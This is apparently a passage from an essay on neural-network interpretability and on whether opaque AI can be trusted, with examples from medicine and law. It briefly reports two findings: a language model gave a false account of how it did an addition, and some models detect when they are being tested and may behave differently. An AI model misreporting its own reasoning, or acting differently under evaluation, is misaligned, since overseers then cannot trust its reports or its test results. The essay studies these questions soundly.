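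The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, so their average is the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, yet the sums are 8 and 10. Near-opposite pairs are difficult too, because their average is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. The formulas for the scores show the difference:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

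In a Pizza network, the score for the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention but not in the standard one. When they removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it was 91.4% accurate, because inputs that are opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on the others.

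Anyone who found the circles in the Pizza network and recognised them from the earlier work would have had a convincing but wrong explanation of it. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others that did not use circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single algorithm, described abstractly enough, covers this variety.

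### Tracing an answer through a language model

Language models are much larger, and their neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to get round this by building a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, introduces the method, which works roughly like this:

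1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons that consists of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.
2. For one particular prompt, correct any differences between the replacement and the original, and copy the original's attention patterns.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. Drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings.
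4. Return to the original model, suppress or activate the features, and check whether its output changes as expected.

In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

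They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features computes an approximate sum, near 92. Another acts as a lookup table for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and gives a last digit of 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was unexpectedly active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a measurement period, and in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

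When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the tracing showed the same approximate sum and last-digit lookup as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which investigates what a model can report. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, describes the paper's new tool, the Jacobian lens. It measures how internal activations affect the words a model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts the model is ready to put into words. The neuroscientists Dehaene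 and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a limited set of information that a person can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this with automatic processes such as adjusting one's posture. If language models likewise can't report or reason with most of their processing, that might help explain the false account of how 36 and 59 were added. But this is only a guess about that case, because the addition experiment used an older model.

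Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Like Thompson and Layzell's partial analysis of the tone circuit, these results can be right about the parts they cover without ruling out important activity elsewhere.

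### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Many researchers look for readable features with sparse autoencoders, which are related to the replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, where each item ideally corresponds to one concept.

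In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simpler and need less computation. Because of this result and earlier failures on other tasks, such as making a model unlearn something, the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

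*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features. In a real model the true features are unknown, so a researcher could easily accept a set of sensible-looking features that misses most of them.

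Sparse autoencoders are still useful despite these results. A probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for, and it needs labelled examples. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that simpler tools may be enough to test it. Few people would have thought to test whether a model uses its addition table to work out when a journal article was published. But if the main benefit of sparse autoencoders is that they suggest hypotheses, researchers should treat the features as suggestions and test them in some other way.

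### Networks with most of their connections missing

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

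They tested the models on 20 simple tasks and used a program to find the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections. An early layer computes one value that is positive for either kind of mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark.

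The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They have also struggled to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied the quotation circuit and two others by hand, choosing these three because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

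They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. In the sparse model, they changed the value that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then translated this change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in another experiment, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon.

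*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, unlike in ordinary models. This supports the idea that sparsity makes networks easier to interpret, but it also suggests that the networks in actual use are much harder to interpret.

### Plausible explanations and true ones

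The model's explanation that it carried the 1 was plausible, and so was the Clock explanation of the Pizza network. To tell whether an explanation is true, researchers need tests that a false one would probably fail.

Interventions are one such test. If a model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, replacing its representation of Texas with one of California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that some of their interventions cannot fail, because their method holds certain activations fixed and so guarantees some of the effects their graphs predict. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. Gao and colleagues found that a circuit could do its task when they fixed everything else in the network at its average value, and that the rest of the network did badly when they removed the circuit.

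An explanation can also predict how a network will behave on inputs the researchers hadn't studied. One of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list contained another list. They found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets among 20 symbols average 0.1, but two among 40 average only 0.05, the same as one among 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

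It made this mistake. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in an earlier comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests they use a similar method. I find this kind of evidence particularly persuasive, because a made-up explanation would be unlikely to predict a mistake nobody had noticed.

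An explanation that passes such tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations. A program can compute XOR in more than one way. For example, it can check whether at least one input is on and whether they are not both on, or it can check whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

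Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that gave the right answers when run alone. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. To test the claim that certain neurons record whether both inputs are on, a researcher can run the network on 1 and 1, copy those neurons' activations into a run on 1 and 0, and check that the output changes from 1 to 0. In all, 159 ways of matching the two algorithms to neurons passed every test of this kind. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so even interventions could not distinguish between them.

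Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

All these networks were tiny, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases that could expose a false explanation. The modular addition network, by contrast, has 12,769 pairs of inputs and 113 scores for each. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, so more demanding tasks may leave fewer explanations to choose from. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and they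 argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

A finer test can sometimes tell two explanations apart. The Clock and the Pizza both give right answers, so researchers distinguished them by the pattern of scores. If two explanations make the same predictions about everything a person wants to know or change, it may not matter which one the person uses. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. But the choice matters if the explanations disagree about an untested case.

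### How far explanation can go

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people can in principle understand intelligence. They point out that scientists once thought life could never be reduced to chemistry and physics, and that such claims have usually turned out to be wrong. They also think intelligence must have some regularity, because the brains that evolved to chip stone axes could later design nuclear reactors. People can already predict much of each other's behaviour without simulating neurons, and researchers have worked out parts of the theory, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

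These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence is permanently mysterious, but they give little reason to think that any particular network can be explained. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand even after decades of study because the machinery behind one behaviour might be scattered over a thousand places. They compare this to fire, which scientists understand well even though nobody can say which bit of a burning log will become the first ember to float away. They also mention Deep Blue, a chess program that people understand because they wrote it by hand. A science of intelligence might therefore help people build a new system that they understand while leaving today's networks largely unexplained.

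Opinions differ on how well trained networks can be explained. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected large gains in explaining them. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite side in their May 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Neel Nanda's position is between these two. He led the work on modular addition, which shows that a nearly complete explanation is sometimes possible, but he also co-wrote both of the 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders failed to beat simpler methods.

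The results up to 2026 give some support to each side. The journal citations are good evidence for regularity inside a large model, because one small mechanism serves many purposes. But Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in the model's responses to simple prompts. The Jacobian lens may identify what a model can report, but this is a much narrower aim than explaining everything it computes. Nobody has explained a large language model as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained their network, and the hardness theorems leave open whether anyone will.

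Gao and colleagues think that describing complicated behaviour in capable models connection by connection would produce enormous circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They also suggest that such models might work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". An enormous circuit could still be accurate, and a program could use it to predict where a model will fail. But a person who could not follow the circuit would have to trust that program, much as they had to trust the original model.

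## Whether a system must be understood before it is trusted

People rely on many things they cannot explain, including painkillers and their own memories. Having to trust an opaque network, or an opaque program that explains one, might therefore be no great problem. The argument that it is a problem has three premises:

1. Nobody should rely on a system without good grounds to expect it to work.
2. Tests alone do not provide such grounds.
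3. Only understanding the system does.

If all three are true, nobody should rely on a system they do not understand. The third premise is the boldest, because even if tests are never enough, a person might have other grounds for relying on a system, or might combine tests with partial knowledge, as Thompson and Layzell did with the tone circuit.

### How good the grounds have to be

The first premise resembles Yudkowsky's complaint that people who build a mysterious AI have no basis for predicting a good outcome. It is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify how strong the grounds for trust must be. Somebody who lets an opaque program choose a film wastes an evening if it chooses badly. A doctor with a sick patient has to do something, so the program's advice need only be better than the doctor's own judgement.

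In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London wants hospitals to compare a system's accuracy with that of the available alternatives. If a hospital picks a readable system that misses more tumours than an opaque one, the choice will harm some patients. Unless readability brings patients benefits that outweigh that harm, London considers a general preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice".

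Having good reason to believe a result may also not be enough to justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately as a precaution, while others would wait for symptoms to avoid exposing the baby to side effects unnecessarily. Both groups may believe the result, and learning how the algorithm reached it would not settle their disagreement.

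Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that belief and action are hard to separate in medicine. Even a program that only diagnoses may contain a judgement about what counts as a normal body. A program that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain to accept for a longer life, and patients cannot question that judgement if they cannot see it.

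This worry is real, but explaining the network's weights may not be the best way to address it. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the program should rank several treatments instead of naming one, and that patients should be told the risks of each. The program's makers can also disclose what they trained it to maximise. Neither measure would reveal a judgement that the program picked up from its training data without anyone noticing.

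### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, and testers draw $n$ cases at random, independently of one another. The chance that it passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. The failure rate at which this chance drops to 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most 1% of cases, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. A single failure among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

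Testing alone can show that a system is reliable enough when people can tolerate some failures, but it becomes impractical when they can tolerate almost none. A common standard for the flight-critical parts of an airliner is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. Engineers would need 3 billion flights without a failure to establish this by testing alone. That is 30 billion hours, or about 3.4 million years. Even a thousand copies running day and night would need about 3,400 years.

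Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They consider two alternatives. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix mistakes, but this also requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one can take over if another fails. If two versions each failed independently on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on only one flight in 10 billion. But the versions might share a weakness, and ruling that out by experiment would take about as much testing as measuring the low failure rate directly. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also finds that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

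These results support the second premise for systems that must almost never fail, but they concern ordinary software, which people had written and could read. Being able to read a program removes the need for all this testing only if somebody can use what they read to prove that certain failures cannot happen. The premise looks wrong for less demanding uses. A hospital that wants a program to misread fewer than one X-ray in 100 needs a few hundred suitable tests, not billions.

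The word "suitable" matters because the limit applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose a program reads 3,000 X-rays without an error, so its error rate is at most 0.1%. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual implant, the tests included about three such patients. At the same level of confidence, three successes show only that the error rate for patients with the implant is at most 63%. At a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the implant, the program could be wrong 6.3% of the time. Some recent language models also detect at times that an input is part of a test, so they may behave differently in use.

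### The asthma rule

No number of past cases could have exposed the fault in the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that compared several methods of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

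The rule described a true pattern. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that doctors considered patients with asthma to be at high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, they died at a lower rate than the general population. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. The team decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of the inputs.

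Some invented numbers show why a test on past records would not have helped. Suppose that 5 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and that 20 would die without it. All the records come from hospitals that gave them this care. If a model predicts a risk $p$ for each of these patients, its average squared error on the records is

$$0.05(1-p)^2 + 0.95p^2$$

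If the outcome occurs in 5% of recorded cases, the mean squared error is 0.0475 for a prediction of 5% and 0.07 for a prediction of 20%. The test therefore gives a worse score to the model that predicts 20%, the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to admit someone. More records from the same hospitals would only increase confidence in the wrong choice. The distribution shift that makes the favoured model dangerous occurs after testing, when the hospital follows the model's advice.

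London disagrees about the lesson. He points out that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that such a model could help find people who need more care than they usually get. He thinks the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. Caruana has since said something similar. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he says a readable pneumonia model is correct for an insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

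They still differ about how a hospital would find out that the model needs repair. London recommends trials that compare a system with standard care and measure what happens to patients. Such a trial could have revealed the danger, but perhaps only after some patients with asthma had died at home. Somebody could also have counted these patients' deaths in the records without a readable model, if they had thought to do so. The readable rules showed a pattern that nobody had gone looking for.

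*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk, reports that a later readable model also associated chest pain and heart disease with lower risk. The rule-learning program had missed both associations, although the speaker believes the neural network had learned them. If the team had corrected the network only for asthma and then used it, these other patients would still have been in danger. Caruana's case is good evidence that a readable model can reveal faults that test scores hide. It is also a reason not to assume that a readable model reveals everything an opaque one has learned from the same data.

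### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

London's main argument against the third premise comes from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug worked.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that this would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Another theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, with similarly bad results. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in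 one large trial, those who took it were more likely to get the disease and more likely to die.

London accepts that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. Structural engineers know the causes at work in a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand. Medical theories are far less complete, so he thinks the result of a careful trial is often more trustworthy than the theory meant to explain it. This seems right, and it refutes the third premise as a general rule.

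A high test score may not be enough to justify trusting a system. A drug trial gives the treatment to randomly chosen patients and compares their outcomes with those of the other patients, whereas most of the medical networks described earlier had only classified existing images or records. London wants hospitals to approve a system for specific tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for specific illnesses, and to keep checking it once it is in use. An opaque system that had passed such a trial and these checks would have much stronger support than one with only a high AUC.

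Véliz and colleagues also point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm's surroundings can change too, even if its developer keeps its weights fixed. In their example, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal district, and an algorithm learns to favour serious diagnoses for patients who live there. The factory closes, the risk falls, and the algorithm begins to recommend unnecessary operations. Such operations are hard to detect because nobody can tell from a removed tumour whether it would have caused trouble.

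### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma offer a more general account of how people could trust an opaque system. They apply reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are entitled to trust their memories on this view, even if they know nothing about how the brain stores them. Similarly, doctors could trust a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy if it is a reliable program. Durán and Jongsma call their version computational reliabilism, and they list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

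- developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- its results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model;
- similar methods have a record of success or failure;
- experts in the field have assessed it.

Only some of this is testing in the narrow sense. An expert may reject a result as medically absurd even when the test set contains no such case, as doctors did with the asthma rule. Durán and Jongsma therefore reject the third premise without claiming that test scores are enough. But their evidence has the same limits as any other record. They mention that one cancer program differed in reliability between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen, and the 3/n rule applies to reliable processes too.

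Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. If a second program explains the first, a doctor has no more reason to trust the explanation than the original result, since the second program may be opaque too. This is a fair objection to anyone who accepts a coloured map or a diagram without checking it, but it fits badly with the rest of their account. A reliabilist can trust an opaque diagnostic program because it has usually been right, and could trust an opaque explaining program for the same reason. Researchers can check whether an explanation is true by changing parts of the network and watching the effect, as they did with the networks that learned modular addition.

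Véliz and colleagues found a related tension. Durán and Jongsma write in one place that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for reliability. If they mean the second, their position is much closer to their opponents' than their title suggests.

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of some other goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they should then pursue that goal directly. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its program treats men and women differently can compare the program's decisions about each. Since interpretability is only one possible way to achieve such goals, she thinks it is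 a mistake to treat the lack of it as the problem itself.

Her advice works well when people know what they are worried about. But nobody had set out to check whether the pneumonia models endangered patients with asthma, so there was no goal to pursue directly until the rule appeared. Interpretability may be valuable partly because it can reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

### The double standard

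Nobody knows how a doctor's brain turns an X-ray into a diagnosis either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that people's decisions are much less transparent than they appear, and concludes that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Young (2022) reports experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that may explain why critics do this. People tend to believe they understand how others make decisions, and they are often mistaken.

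A judge who is asked to explain a sentence gives reasons, not an account of neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that a machine's decisions need only the same kind of explanation. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by treating the machine as if it knew the rules and wanted to win than by studying its circuits. In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that this kind of explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided it matches what the system actually does.

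The argument depends heavily on that condition. Anyone who treated AlphaZero as a player that wanted to win could predict that it would choose a strong move, but grandmasters still needed many examples to see why some of its moves were strong. The stance fits the network that steered Pomerleau's Humvee even less well. Saying that it "wanted" to stay on the road would have summarised its behaviour well until it reached the bridge, but would not have shown that it relied on the grass beside the road. Zerilli accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations.

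In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so the hidden processes in one person's brain are much like those in another's, and people have had a long time to learn what those processes lead to. Opaque AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. A hidden process in a person may lead to a racist decision, but probably of a familiar kind, whereas a machine might discriminate in ways that nobody has seen before or knows how to look for. Hill adds that if new kinds of human appeared as quickly and varied as much, it would be unwise to trust them with decisions too.

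Zech's pneumonia networks support this, since no radiologist would diagnose pneumonia by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. But Hill overstates the contrast in one respect. Copies of a trained network are more alike than any two doctors, so testing one copy tests them all. They also share every fault, so the same mistake could occur in a thousand hospitals at once. Hill's argument is also about experience as much as understanding. He suggests that the difference between people and machines might disappear if people had observed one slowly changing kind of opaque AI for a long time. A long enough record could then replace an explanation, which is roughly what a reliabilist would say.

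### Whether explanations help their users

An accurate explanation may still fail to improve anyone's decisions. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it stops a system from working on new patients or stops doctors from making good decisions with it. Researchers can measure how good those decisions are.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and everyone with a model saw the same prediction. Some people had a model that used two of the facts, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, half could see how much the model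 added for each fact, and half saw only its prediction.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for how few bedrooms there were, so its predictions for these flats were far too high.

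People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it better. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people who had the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. But on ordinary flats they followed its advice no more closely, even though everyone would have done better, on average, by copying their model.

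The most surprising result was that people who could see how the model priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms corrected its prediction less than people who could not. The bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the predicted price, and people in the transparent groups could see the figure that led to this. On the other unusual flat, whose real price was known, people with a transparent model made larger errors than those with an opaque one, and people with no model made the smallest.

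A second experiment, with prices scaled down to normal American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those shown a transparent model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that a flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra figures had overwhelmed people and distracted them from the flat.

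The participants were not property experts, and an expert might have noticed the bathrooms. Still, the experiments pose a problem for the third premise. Participants could read the model and predict what it would do, but this did not help them recognise when it was wrong. For that, they had to compare the model with what they knew about flats, and studying the model seems to have left them less attention for the comparison.

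Explanations of neural networks are usually less faithful than a list of a linear model's weights. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticise heat maps like the attention maps in the retina study. These maps show where in an image a network responded to something, but not what it responded to. Doctors tend to assume that the network responded to what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers find faults, but do not expect the methods to justify decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough testing instead.

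An experiment with clinicians supports part of this criticism. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from a model deliberately biased, for example, to predict pneumonia in very old patients. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

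| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | up 2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | down 9.1 points |

The heat maps could have alerted clinicians to the bias, because they sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. But the difference of about two points was small enough to be due to chance.

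*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to such criticism by arguing that even an approximate explanation can give users a working understanding of a system, make clinicians who use it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. The figures for the ordinary model are compatible with a small benefit. But the strongest reason to give doctors an explanation is to protect patients when the system is wrong, and in both experiments the explanations did little or nothing to protect them.

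### Checking the product

People don't need to trust a system when they can check its output. If an opaque program reports that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it, regardless of how the program found the numbers or how often it is wrong.

Eamon Duede (2023), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that philosophers have exaggerated the harm opacity does to science because they have overlooked this way of using networks. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. Its success suggested a connection that nobody had noticed, which they eventually stated as a theorem and proved. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem. Several earlier cases also fit this pattern. Stokes and colleagues tested halicin on bacteria and mice, and the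 Princeton team measured the chips it had made.

The proof of the four-colour theorem raised a different difficulty, because people could understand the program behind it but the output was too long for them to check. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. Some mathematicians and philosophers were unhappy with a proof that no person could read through. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that could be verified by Coq, the program that later checked the proof about five-state Turing machines. Anyone who accepts the proof on this basis relies on the part of Coq that checks each step, which is small enough for experts to examine and has been tested on many other proofs.

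A trained network is a source that people do not understand. If it writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks each step, a mathematician can accept the verified proof without knowing how the network works or how often it makes mistakes. If the network writes the proof in ordinary prose, somebody has to read it as critically as any other unreviewed work.

Even after Lean has verified a proof, a person has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author claims. For example, if somebody carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof of Goldbach's conjecture, because every even number greater than 2 is the sum of 1 and another odd number.

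In these cases the mathematician relies on the checker, not the network, so they do not strictly refute the third premise. They do show that people can gain a great deal from a system they neither understand nor trust. How far this extends depends on whether anyone can check a result before they have to act on it. Nobody can check beforehand a prediction that a patient will survive pneumonia at home. If the hospital admits the patient instead, it may never learn whether the prediction was right.

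Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, which they can do without seeing how the algorithm works. If a program directs a radiologist to a hairline fracture she had overlooked, she can look again and see it for herself. But if a program predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, an ophthalmologist who checks the photograph will do only a little better than guessing, and has to rely on the program's past accuracy.

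## Decisions about people: the duty to give reasons, and whether readable models are less accurate

A radiologist can check the X-ray herself when a program points out a fracture, but when a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, she can't check its decision that way. She knows her income and debts but not how the program used them, so she can't tell whether it made a mistake. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have given people in her position a right to reasons. For decisions like this, the claim that algorithms must be understandable is partly a legal claim, and whether it is true depends on what those reasons have to contain.

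### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

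Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. That phrase comes from recital 71 in the regulation's introduction, which helps courts interpret the law but is not itself binding. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, nevertheless thought the regulation would create such a right. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least describe how the inputs relate to the predictions, including which features matter most.

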